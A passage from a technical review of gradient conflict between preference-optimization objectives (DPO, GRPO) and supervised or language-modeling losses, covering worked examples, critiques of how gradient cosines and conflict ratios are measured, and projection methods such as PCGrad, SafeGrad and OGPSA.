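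A method that treats every negative dot product as a fault would therefore intervene even when the model has reached the trade-off the developer chose. The measured cosine can be far from the −1 expected at an exact optimum, because training usually stops earlier and batches are noisy. But a falling cosine during training may only mean that the model is approaching that trade-off.

### Chosen and rejected responses in DPO

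DPO has a source of conflict within the preference loss itself. Let g_w be the gradient of the log-probability of the preferred, or chosen, response, and g_l that of the rejected one. For a single comparison, DPO's descent direction is

d_pref = βc(g_w − g_l)

The factor c lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when training starts from the reference model, and it shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what a small step does to each log-probability. Up to a common positive factor,

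- the chosen log-probability changes by ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩
- the rejected log-probability changes by ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so DPO meets its objective of widening the gap. But the chosen response becomes more likely only if the dot product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is smaller than ‖g_w‖², and the rejected one becomes less likely only if it is smaller than ‖g_l‖². When the dot product lies between the two squared lengths, both probabilities rise or fall together. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response's probability on the other's gradient *gradient entanglement*. They often found the rejected gradient to be longer, which in this case makes both probabilities fall.

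The condition for the chosen response is also a test for gradient conflict. g_w is the descent direction of a language modeling loss on the chosen response, so if DPO lowers the probability of that response, it conflicts with supervised training on the answers people preferred.

Similar wording in the two responses makes the problem worse. When each response is a single token and the two differ, their gradients tend to oppose each other. In the three-token example, the gradients for B and C have a dot product of −0.12, so DPO can raise the probability of one and lower that of the other. Longer responses often share many words, which produce similar gradients and increase the dot product.

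Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. When the chosen and rejected answers were only "Positive" and "Negative", the gradients of the two answers soon had a negative cosine similarity, and the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the cosine similarity was positive and the chosen answer became less likely. Its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" still opposed each other, but those for some shared words had cosine similarities close to 1.

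The experiment supports the role of shared words better than the exact condition. With shared endings, the measured gradients did not violate the condition, but the probability of the chosen response still fell. The researchers suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. They also trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on comparisons of summaries, where standard DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected summaries.

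When both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition and argue that the probability moves mainly to whichever response was already most likely under the model. They prompted a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and ran DPO on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving the model's most likely answer out of both sets. The correct answers gained probability and the listed incorrect ones lost it, but the omitted answer also gained probability.

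### Adding a likelihood term to DPO

A common repair is to add the language modeling loss on the chosen response, with a coefficient λ. The descent direction becomes (βc + λ)g_w − βc·g_l, so the chosen gradient now has a larger weight than the rejected one. As an illustration, let ‖g_w‖² = 1, ‖g_l‖² = 2.25 and ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ = 1.2, and measure changes in units of βc times the step size:

| Weight of g_w relative to g_l | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability |
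|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard DPO) | −0.20 | −1.05 |
| 1.5 | +0.30 | −0.45 |
| 5 | +3.80 | +3.75 |

A modest extra weight makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A large extra weight raises the likelihood of both by nearly the same amount, so training comes close to just imitating the chosen responses. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length, which gives the middle row for these numbers.

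For Llama 3, Meta added a language modeling term to the DPO loss, with a coefficient of 0.2 and β = 0.1. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the term helped keep the desired formatting and prevent chosen responses from losing probability. Meta also excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a reply, from the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both responses, and leaving them in could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta suggested that this happened because the loss pushed the probability of the same tokens up and down at once.

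Other coefficients are much larger. In their summarization experiments, Yuan and colleagues used λ = 1 for three methods with a likelihood term (CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF) and λ = 50 for DPOP. DPOP's extra term acts only while the model being trained gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose with all four methods.

As with γ, the effect of these values depends on how the likelihood term is normalized. At the start of training with β = 0.1, βc is 0.05. If the likelihood term sums over tokens, λ = 0.2 gives the chosen gradient five times the weight of the rejected one. If it averages over a response of 284 tokens, the mean length in Meta's preference data, the chosen gradient gets only about 1.4% more weight than the rejected one.

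Raising the probability of the chosen answers does not guarantee that the model will give better answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with and without a supervised term on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's. Adding the term raised the win rate from 91.67% to 93.52% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but lowered it from 94.66% to 92.15% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 79.63% to 66.50% for OLMo-7B-SFT. Like SFT, the term cannot replace the pretraining loss, because it trains only on answers.

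### Sparse gradients

The overlap that entangles the two responses may also limit how much DPO interferes with other abilities. When g_w and g_l are similar, most of their entries cancel in the difference. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) computed β(g_w − g_l) for five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Between 91% and 95% of the entries were near zero, compared with between 4% and 20% for the supervised gradient g_w alone.

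If "near zero" means below a fixed size, the comparison exaggerates the difference, because only the DPO vector includes the factor β, which is usually well below 1. A second measurement avoids this problem. Sasaki and Sato selected the largest 1% of entries in the average gradient for each of two preference datasets, then calculated the share of all selected positions that appeared in both sets. In GPT-2 models, this share was 49% to 68% for supervised training and 11% to 25% for DPO. Multiplying every entry by β does not change which entries are largest, so DPO does seem to concentrate its changes on more task-specific parameters.

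The pairs here were two preference datasets, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than preference data and pretraining text. If the result extends to pretraining text, a DPO gradient would have few large entries that could conflict with d_LM. Those few could still do damage if the pretraining loss curves sharply along them. The cancellation also depends on shared wording, and Sasaki and Sato expect it to weaken or vanish when the two responses have nothing in common. A likelihood term would probably make the update denser again, because nothing cancels the multiple of g_w that it adds.

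### The claim that supervised and reinforcement learning do not conflict

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, argue that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning optimize one common objective and can share a loss "without intrinsic conflict". Their objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − μ · KL(π_demo(y | x) ‖ π_θ(y | x))

Here π_demo is the distribution that the demonstrations came from, and μ is a fixed weight. The gradient of the KL term is the supervised gradient on the demonstrations, multiplied by μ. By reweighting the demonstrations as if the model had sampled them, the researchers write both parts in a single form, the *unified policy gradient estimator*:

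mask × (1/π_ref) × advantage × ∇π_θ

The mask switches off updates that would be unstable, as PPO's clipping does. The advantage measures how good a response is, and π_ref is the probability used to reweight the response, which need not come from DPO's frozen reference model. Setting the advantage to 1 and π_ref to π_θ gives the supervised gradient, while other choices give PPO and several newer algorithms.

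The algebra is useful for comparing algorithms, but it does not show that the gradients agree. The common objective is a weighted sum of a reward and a supervised loss, and any two differentiable losses can be added this way, even if their gradients conflict. The three-token example with γ = 1 is a case of this objective, with the text frequencies as π_demo and μ = 1. At its optimum, the gradients of the two parts have a cosine of −1.

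Whether the two gradients conflict depends on what the demonstrations contain. If every demonstration in that example were B, the supervised direction would start at (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), parallel to the reward direction. This is close to the case Lv and colleagues consider, where the demonstrations are worked solutions to the same mathematics problems on which the model earns its reward. They also assume that the sampling distribution covers every response the model might give, and acknowledge that real datasets are too limited to meet these conditions. Pretraining text, by contrast, responds to different prompts or to none, and predicting it well earns no reward.

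Their training method, Hybrid Post-Training, does not test the claim directly either. For each problem, the model generates eight answers. If its accuracy is above a threshold, it trains on those answers with reinforcement learning; otherwise it trains on the worked solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.7% on six mathematics benchmarks with this method, against 46.5% with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. But the method never adds the two gradients for the same attempt at a problem, so it could do well whether or not they conflict.

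## What measurements of gradient angles show

Most published gradient cosines for language models are close to zero. A cosine near zero may mean that the objectives are unrelated, or that noise has hidden a real conflict. Whether these can be told apart depends on how researchers measured the angle and what they compare it with.

### Choices in the measurement

A cosine over the whole model can hide differences between its parts. The whole-model dot product is the sum of the dot products of the separate modules, such as the attention layers and the output layer, so modules with long gradients count most. Suppose a model has two modules. In the first, the two objectives' gradients each have length 1 and their cosine is 0.5. In the second, they each have length 3 and their cosine is −0.5. The whole-model cosine is −0.4, even though the gradients point in similar directions in the first module.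 If the gradients were the same length in both modules, the whole-model cosine would be zero. Measuring the cosine separately for each layer helps reveal these differences.

Most studies measure raw gradients, but the optimizer rescales them before updating the weights. Muon, for example, gives all the independent directions in a weight matrix's gradient equal strength. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a pair of gradient matrices that are almost opposite before this rescaling and perpendicular after it. Suppose the descent directions are diag(10, 1) for preferences and diag(−10, 1) for language modeling, where diag lists a matrix's diagonal entries. Their cosine is −0.98. Rescaling turns them into diag(1, 1) and diag(−1, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

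The change in language modeling loss depends on the raw language modeling gradient and the optimizer's actual step, so neither cosine determines it. For a step along diag(1, 1), the dot product with diag(−10, 1) is −9, so the loss still rises.

The measured cosine also depends on how much data each gradient is computed from. With one small batch, it describes a single update and includes sampling noise. Averaging the gradients over many batches before comparing them reduces that noise, so the cosine describes the objectives themselves. *ORPG* (2026), which compares gradients of different rewards, notes that a training step can have a positive average cosine even though some updates within it conflict.

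### What unrelated gradients look like

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.00001 in a model with 7 billion parameters. Their dot product is negative half the time, so the natural baseline for a *conflict ratio*, the share of training steps at which the two gradients have a negative dot product, is 50%, not zero. Over n independent steps, chance alone typically moves the ratio by about 50/√n percentage points, which is 5 points for 100 steps and 1 point for 2,500. *CORD* (2026) reports a ratio of 48.2% for reinforcement learning against distillation over 2,741 mini-batches, which is about what unrelated gradients would give.

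Researchers sometimes argue that high dimension hides real relationships between directions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares training gradients with the direction from an aligned model back to its pretrained version. The cosine over all parameters was only about 0.006, even where significant correlations existed. The paper attributes the low value to the geometry of billion-dimensional spaces and restricts the comparison to the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most. This raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119 in one module of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

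High dimension makes unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular, but it doesn't shrink the cosine between related ones. With a billion parameters, a cosine of 0.006 is almost 200 times the standard deviation for random vectors. Measuring over selected parameters makes the number easier to read, but cosines over different selections are not comparable, and the dot product over 1,000 parameters no longer predicts how the whole step changes the loss.

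### How noise hides a conflict

A more likely reason for tiny cosines is that each batch gradient consists mostly of noise. Write a measured gradient as the true gradient g plus an independent error, and let s be the true gradient's share of the measured squared length. Errors in the two gradients cancel out of the dot product on average, but they still lengthen both vectors, so

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(s₁ s₂)

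If the true gradient makes up 1% of each measured gradient's squared length, a true cosine of −0.5 appears as about −0.005. The next table shows the same conflict at increasing noise levels, assuming that individual measurements have a standard deviation of 0.003.

| True gradient's share of squared length | Average measured cosine | Negative measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.5 | nearly 100% |
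| 10% | −0.05 | nearly 100% |
| 1% | −0.005 | 95% |
| 0.1% | −0.0005 | 57% |

The objectives conflict equally strongly in all four rows, and averaging the gradients over more data makes the conflict visible again. If the share is 1% for one batch, it is about 50% for the average of 100 batches, and the measured cosine changes from −0.005 to −0.25.

Comparing two batches of the same objective shows how noisy the measurement is. Both batches have the same true gradient, so the true cosine is 1 and the measured cosine estimates s. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, made this check on Janus-Pro, a model that answers questions about images and also generates images. They used a DPO loss for each ability and computed a separate gradient for each of 200 preference pairs on LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model.

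For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average cosine between the gradients of the two objectives was −0.0001, and 47.5% of the measurements were negative. Between batches of the same objective, the cosine was only 0.040 for understanding and 0.006 for generation. Dividing −0.0001 by √(0.040 × 0.006) gives a corrected cosine of about −0.006, with a margin of very roughly 0.03 either way. This correction is crude, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that the two gradients are close to perpendicular. The cosines were also near zero at each of the 30 layers, so it is unlikely that opposing values from different modules cancelled out.

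The results for the 1-billion-parameter model are harder to dismiss. Its average cosine was −0.003, which Rao and Rachuri place well within the range for orthogonal vectors, but 79.8% of the measurements were negative. Chance alone would move that share only a few points from 50%. If the smaller model's gradients were as noisy as the larger one's, the true cosine would be about −0.19, a moderate conflict.

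The scatter of these measurements also shows that the 1/√d formula can underestimate how large cosines get by chance. The adapters have on the order of 100 million parameters, so cosines between random directions would have a spread of about 0.0001. The measured spread for the larger model was 0.0029, which the formula would give for only about 120,000 dimensions. This happens because real gradients concentrate much of their length in relatively few directions.

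Perpendicular gradients can still interfere when one is much longer than the other. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the generation gradient was about 14 times as long as the understanding gradient. Training on understanding alone raised the question-answering score by 0.263 on a six-point scale, but training on the equally weighted sum of the two losses erased the gain. Generation did not improve either, and its loss ended near its starting value of log 2. The generation gradient therefore dominated the combined update while providing little useful information.

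### A conflict ratio of one half

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, report a conflict ratio for SFT and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The RL method was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the group average. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both objectives together and averaged the ratio over windows of ten steps:

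| Steps | Conflict ratio | Steps | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.499 | 51–60 | 0.505 |
| 11–20 | 0.505 | 61–70 | 0.513 |
| 21–30 | 0.506 | 71–80 | 0.505 |
| 31–40 | 0.505 | 81–90 | 0.502 |
| 41–50 | 0.501 | 91–100 | 0.512 |

The overall average ratio was 0.505, close to the one half that two unrelated gradients would produce at any step of training. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues instead interpret it as a persistent directional conflict that makes joint training difficult.

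The ratio is reported without a formula or any cosines. It is most likely the share of individual parameters whose two gradient entries have opposite signs. It cannot be the share of steps with a negative whole-model dot product, because a share of ten steps must be a multiple of 0.1, so it could not be 0.499. Counting opposite signs ignores the size of the entries. For example, the vectors (10, 1, −1) and (10, −1, 1) disagree in sign on two of three entries but have a cosine of 0.96.

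The fraction of entries with opposite signs is above 0.5 in nine of the ten windows, which could indicate a weak conflict. If the entries of the two gradients followed a joint normal distribution, 50.5% opposite signs would correspond to a cosine of about −0.016. Noise also pushes this fraction towards one half, so the true cosine could be further from zero. Without a comparison between two SFT batches, or two GRPO batches, the fraction is not evidence for or against a strong conflict.

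The paper's second piece of evidence has the same problem. It compares two models trained from the same starting point, one only with SFT and the other only with RL. The total changes in their weights had opposite signs for 44.91% of the parameters, which the paper calls severe interference, but unrelated changes would have opposite signs for 50%. The lower figure may reflect mild agreement, or parameters that one of the methods left exactly unchanged, since a change of zero has no sign. Among the 10% of parameters that RL changed most, 48.33% had opposite signs.

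That figure fell to 7.1% when the researchers also set all but the largest 10% of the SFT changes to zero. The drop doesn't show that the remaining entries agree, because the calculation still divides by all the selected RL entries, most of which may no longer have an SFT entry to disagree with. If the two selections overlapped only by chance, they would share 10% of their entries, and about half of those, or 5% of the selected RL entries, would have opposite signs.

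Joint training, which added an SFT loss to RL, averaged 40.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, below both SFT alone (44.1%) and RL alone (45.5%). Running SFT first and RL second gave 48.2%, and a weighted sum of the weight changes from separate SFT and RL training gave 49.3%. One alternative explanation for the poor joint result is that the two objectives differed in strength. The total weight change from SFT was about 30 times as long as the change from RL. This partly reflects training settings, because the SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL rate for the source models the researchers trained themselves.

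### One task against another

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared tasks under the same training method, pairing one SFT loss with another and one RL objective with another. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, on mathematics, science, programming or logic puzzles. SFT used worked solutions from a teacher model, and RL used GRPO with 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty.

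SFT on one task raised accuracy on that task by 4.0 percentage points on average and lowered it on the other three by 5.1. RL raised accuracy on the trained task by 6.8 points and on the others by about 2. When the researchers trained on all four tasks in sequence, accuracy on logic puzzles went from 31% to 9% with SFT and to 43% with RL. Logic puzzles came last, so no later task could have overwritten them, and forgetting alone does not explain the drop with SFT.

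Their explanation starts from how GRPO weights its answers. Let S_k be the gradient of the log-probability of answer k, and A_k its *advantage*, the reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The gradient for one problem is

g = (1/G) Σ A_k S_k, with Σ A_k = 0

Because the advantages add up to zero, any component that all G answers share drops out. Only the differences between the answers' gradients remain. SFT has no such cancellation. The researchers then bound the expected dot product between tasks i and j:

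- for SFT, its size is at most M_i M_j, where M is the typical length of the gradient on a worked solution
- for GRPO, its size is at most V_i V_j, where V is the typical distance of an answer's gradient from the group average

Measurements on 200 examples per task gave these orders of magnitude, shown with the total weight changes after training:

| Quantity | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Length of log-probability gradient | 7.1 | 0.1 |
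| Distance from group average | – | 0.01 |
| Cosine between tasks' gradients | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Length of total weight change | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| Cosine between tasks' weight changes | 0.1 to 1 | 0.00001 |

With these values, the bound is about 50 for SFT and 0.0001 for RL. Both bounds hold because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. They limit how much a step for one task can change another task's loss, but they do not depend on the angle between the gradients, so they cannot show whether the step helps or harms the other task.

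To bound the angle, Zhu and colleagues also assume that every S_k is the sum of a direction μ shared across tasks and a remainder whose length is a small fraction η of μ's. The cosine between two SFT gradients is then at least (1 − 2η − η²)/(1 + η)². For η = 0.1 that is 0.65, well above the measured 0.1, so the remainders in real gradients cannot be that small. For RL, the shared direction cancels and the cosine is at most γ_ij G/(1 − γ_in G), where G is the number of answers, γ_ij is the largest cosine between remainders from different tasks, and γ_in is the largest within a task. With 16 answers and both cosines at 0.01, the limit is 0.19. The result guarantees nearly perpendicular gradients only if the remainders are already nearly perpendicular.

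The assumption also fits RL poorly. The log-probability gradients of all possible answers to a prompt, weighted by the answers' probabilities, average exactly to zero. In the earlier three-token example, 0.5 S_A + 0.3 S_B + 0.2 S_C = 0. If the gradients of most answers share a large component, rare answers must have large opposite gradients to balance it. Cancellation does occur in GRPO, but it may remove less than the theory suggests.

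SFT had higher cosines and did more harm, which is puzzling because a positive cosine means that a small step for one task lowers the other's loss. Part of the explanation is that Zhu and colleagues count any large dot product as interference, whatever its sign. Some of their SFT weight changes pointed in opposing directions, as with mathematics and programming, but a high positive cosine can also precede real damage. Suppose a model has one parameter x, starting at 0, and two tasks have losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x − 10)². Both descent directions initially point the same way, so the cosine is 1. The gradients oppose each other only after x passes 1, but training fully on the second task moves x to 10 and raises the first task's loss from 0.5 to 40.5.

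Long steps make such overshooting more likely, and the SFT weight changes were about 250 times as long as the RL ones. Accuracy can also fall while the SFT losses improve, for instance if the model copies the teacher's style without its skill. The contrast between SFT and RL therefore does not isolate the effect of angle. The researchers also added up separately trained weight changes, and the sum kept about 94% of single-task performance for RL and 65% for SFT. This test does not isolate the effect of angle either, because the sum of four short changes stays close to the original model whatever the angles between them.

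Combining models trained with RL on different tasks sometimes lowered performance on both. Combining a model trained on games such as Sudoku and mazes with the mathematics model reduced performance by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on games. Combining the games and programming models reduced performance on the two tasks by 3.3% and 4.9%. A two-dimensional map of the gradients showed heavy overlap between games and the other two tasks, but such a map only shows which gradients are similar, not whether their steps help or harm performance.

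### Preference gradients against pretraining text

No study appears to have reported the angle between a preference optimization gradient and the gradient of the loss on pretraining text. Sun and colleagues compute DPO gradients and gradients on general-ability data in the same run, but they leave "gradient-conflict diagnostics" to future work.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, infer the angle between gradients from vocabulary. They argue that a DPO example whose words rarely occur in general-ability data has a gradient nearly perpendicular to that data's gradient, and so leaves general abilities intact. They tested this by sorting preference examples by word similarity to general data and training on each group separately. The loss of general ability was 0.95 points for the least similar group, then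 1.43, 0.73 and 0.84 for the next three. The loss did not rise consistently with similarity, as it should have if vocabulary determined the conflict.

Total weight changes provide further indirect evidence. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.06 between the changes that DPO and SFT made to Qwen3-4B. The two methods therefore moved the model in mostly different directions, but the slight overlap is far more than random directions would typically show in a model of this size. A total change combines thousands of steps, so it does not show whether the gradients opposed each other during training.

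The SFT measurements are only a partial substitute for the missing one. SFT is also language modeling, but the worked solutions answer the same kinds of problems that earn the reward, so the two objectives are more likely to agree than preference optimization and language modeling on web pages. The SFT gradient is also substantial from the first step, so a ratio that stays at 0.5 for 100 steps of SFT and GRPO is weak evidence about a pretraining gradient that grows from near zero.

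Distillation is a weaker substitute for language modeling because it trains a model to match a teacher rather than to predict a corpus. Comparisons within pretraining are no better. *PiKE* (2025) reports that gradients from different pretraining sources rarely conflict, but it compares language modeling losses only with each other.

*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) found that, in models that predict properties of molecules, gradient cosines matched the known relationships between tasks when the tasks shared more than 40% of their molecules, but not when they shared less than 30%. Preference prompts and pretraining text share almost no inputs, so the cosine between their gradients may not show how closely the two objectives are related, though the finding may not carry over to language models. The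 dot product of two accurate gradients still predicts how a small step changes each loss, whatever inputs the gradients came from. Predicting the finished model's performance is harder, and *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that the number of gradient conflicts did not track final performance.

A direct measurement would need four gradients at each of several checkpoints, two from independent batches of preference data and two from independent batches of pretraining text. The cosine between two gradients of the same objective estimates the noise, and the cosines between gradients of different objectives, corrected for that noise, estimate the conflict. The dot product of the raw pretraining gradient and the optimizer's actual step would give the expected change in pretraining loss. The noise correction would be unreliable early in training because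 nearly all of the measured pretraining gradient is noise at that stage.

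## Projecting out the conflicting part of a gradient

A training program that computes the preference and language modeling gradients separately can change them before adding them. Projection methods subtract the part of one gradient that points against the other. The best-known projection method is PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), which Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). They tested it on image tasks and simulated robot control, and other researchers have since adapted it to language models.

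### How PCGrad builds an update

For two objectives, each update has four steps:

1. Compute both gradients at the same parameters.
2. Take their dot product. If it is zero or positive, add the gradients unchanged.
3. If it is negative, subtract from each gradient its component along the other's original gradient.
4. Add the two results and pass the sum to the optimizer.

Written with descent directions, step 3 replaces d_pref with

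d_pref − (⟨d_pref, d_LM⟩ / ‖d_LM‖²) d_LM

and changes d_LM in the same way, with the roles swapped. The new preference direction is perpendicular to d_LM, so a small step along it leaves the language modeling loss unchanged to first order.

In the earlier example, d_pref = (1, 0) and d_LM = (−1, 2). Projection turns them into (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2), which add up to (0.8, 2.4). A step of size 0.01 lowers the preference loss by 0.008 and the language modeling loss by 0.04, while the plain sum leaves the preference loss unchanged.

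The same update equals 2 d_pref + 1.2 d_LM. A developer who had set γ to 0.6 and doubled the step size would have taken exactly this step. For any conflicting pair, PCGrad's weights are

- 1 + |cos| · ‖d_LM‖/‖d_pref‖ on d_pref
- 1 + |cos| · ‖d_pref‖/‖d_LM‖ on d_LM

PCGrad's update is a weighted sum of the two gradients, with weights that change at each step. If the gradients have the same length, the weights are equal, and the update points in the same direction as the plain sum but is longer. Adam largely cancels a constant change in length. When the lengths differ, PCGrad changes the direction by giving the shorter gradient more weight.

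At the cosines usually measured in language models, the weights barely change. For example, if the cosine is −0.01 and one gradient is ten times as long as the other, the shorter gradient gets a weight of 1.1 and the longer one gets 1.001.

With more than two objectives, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others one at a time, in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, notes that the random order matters a good deal in practice. It suggests this means that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

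### Where PCGrad stops

Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges for two convex losses if the step size is at most 1/L, where L bounds the curvature of the summed loss. It reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the two gradients have a cosine of −1. At such a point both projected gradients are zero, so training stops regardless of the original gradients' lengths.

PCGrad can stop at any point where the gradients are exactly opposed, whereas minimizing L_pref + γL_LM with a fixed γ ends only where d_pref = −γ d_LM, so the developer's γ selects one trade-off. Multiplying d_LM by γ before applying PCGrad does not give the developer this control, because close to a point where the gradients are opposed, the two weighted gradients end up equally long for every γ.

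This matters for a pretrained model, which may start at or near a minimum of the language modeling loss and therefore close to the Pareto front. In the three-token example, the gradients are almost exactly opposed after the first preference step, when the rewarded token B has a probability of 0.374. From there, training on the plain sum with γ = 1 raises B's probability to 0.548. PCGrad raises the reward about 20 times more slowly at first and stops with B at about 0.38. With a smaller first step, it would stop even earlier.

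Yu and colleagues expect noise to prevent this, since two minibatch gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed. They saw no such slowdown in their experiments. But if noise keeps training going, the outcome depends on batch size, because averaging over more data exposes more of the true conflict and strengthens PCGrad's correction.

They do not hold that conflict is harmful by itself. Their concern is conflict combined with very unequal gradient lengths and high curvature, where the longer gradient dominates the step and the shorter one's loss rises more than the first-order estimate predicts. A second theorem gives sufficient conditions for one PCGrad update to reach a lower summed loss than one plain update. The first is

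cos ≤ −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

For a cosine of −0.1, one gradient must be about 20 times as long as the other. The theorem also requires high curvature and a step size of at least 2/L, twice the limit in the convergence theorem. If the loss is quadratic, a plain step that meets these conditions does not lower the summed loss. The theorem thus compares PCGrad with a step that is too long, which a lower learning rate could also fix.

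### Protecting one objective

PCGrad treats both objectives alike. Other methods protect one objective by leaving its gradient intact and projecting only the other gradient. Some of these methods project at every step, while others do so only when the two gradients conflict. Projecting at every step also removes any part of the projected gradient that would have helped the protected objective.

The next table applies several rules to the example pair, with a step size of 0.01 and γ = 1.

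| Rule | Update | Weights on d_pref and d_LM | Change in preference loss | Change in language modeling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 2) | 1 and 1 | 0 | −0.04 |
| PCGrad | (0.8, 2.4) | 2 and 1.2 | −0.008 | −0.04 |
| Protect preferences, add both | (1, 2) | 2 and 1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Protect language modeling, add both | (−0.2, 2.4) | 1 and 1.2 | +0.002 | −0.05 |
| Projected preference gradient alone | (0.8, 0.4) | 1 and 0.2 | −0.008 | 0 |
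| Drop language modeling under conflict | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Keeping one loss from increasing can raise the other, as the fourth row shows. The rule in each row produces a weighted sum of the original directions, and only the weights differ.

Protection also depends on how accurately the protected gradient is measured. If the true gradient accounts for a share s of the measured gradient's squared length, projecting at every step removes, on average, a share s of the true conflict. At s = 1%, 99% of the first-order harm remains. Early in preference training, when the average pretraining gradient is close to zero, projecting against the gradient from a single batch would protect very little.

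*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a method for preserving a model's safety while a customer fine-tunes it on data that may contain harmful examples. It combines a supervised loss on the customer's data with a loss that keeps answers to harmful prompts close to the original model's. The cosine between the two gradients fell steadily from 0.02 for harmless data to −0.16 for entirely harmful data. When the gradients conflict, the method projects out the conflicting part of the customer's gradient, then adds the safety gradient with a weight of 1.

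Averaged over mixtures with 5% to 25% harmful data, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers 4.0% of the time after fine-tuning with SafeGrad, 49.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 22.8% when 100 safety examples were mixed into the customer's 1,000. Those 100 examples made up only 9% of the mixture, whereas SafeGrad adds a safety gradient at every step. Yi and colleagues varied the safety weight from 0.5 to 100 with projection, but they report no results for a weighted sum without it, so the gain may come mostly from the extra weight on safety rather than from projection.

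*CGL* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate phone apps, one category of apps after another. It combines SFT with GRPO and, when their gradients conflict, projects the conflicting part out of the supervised gradient. With Qwen2.5-VL 3B, adding projection raised the share of correct steps from 81.90% to 82.10%. Adjusting the supervised weight during training instead gave 82.23%, and doing both gave 82.33%. Fixed weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.01 gave 81.62%, 81.58% and 81.90%. Only these three fixed weights were tested, and the lowest gave the best result.

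*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the bluntest rule. Its model guesses a text's category, reasons about it and then answers. A supervised loss trains the guess, and reinforcement learning trains the rest. Whenever the dot product of the two gradients is not positive, the method discards the supervised loss for that step. At a cosine of −0.05, projection would remove a component only 5% as long as the supervised gradient, while *GTA* removes the whole gradient. On the movie-review benchmark SST-5, Qwen2.5 3B reached 61.6% accuracy with *GTA*, compared with 60.7% for supervised training and 58.6% for GRPO. Zeng and colleagues fixed both loss weights at 1 and did not test the method without the conflict rule.

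### OGPSA: keeping safety training away from two directions

Sun and colleagues ran the most detailed test on an alignment tax, using their method OGPSA (Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment). They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples with SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals that served as desired answers, and for DPO the rejected answers were the most unsafe ones in the source dataset.

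OGPSA first computes two reference gradients. One comes from 200 samples of UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts with rated answers, and the other from 200 samples of HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with invented ones. The method makes the two gradients perpendicular to each other and scales them to length 1, giving vectors u₁ and u₂ that span a plane, the *reference subspace*. At each training step it replaces the safety gradient g with

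g − ⟨g, u₁⟩u₁ − ⟨g, u₂⟩u₂

The negative of the projected safety gradient lowers the safety loss fastest among all directions that leave both reference losses unchanged to first order. OGPSA projects at every step, whether or not the gradients conflict, and never adds the reference gradients to the update. It recomputes the reference gradients every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 steps in DPO, or about 8 and 16 times per run at the listed batch size.

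Refreshing the subspace is important because the gradients change during training. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen scored 3.61% after SFT with regular refreshes and 1.02% with a subspace computed only once. After DPO, the scores were 3.35% and 1.50%.

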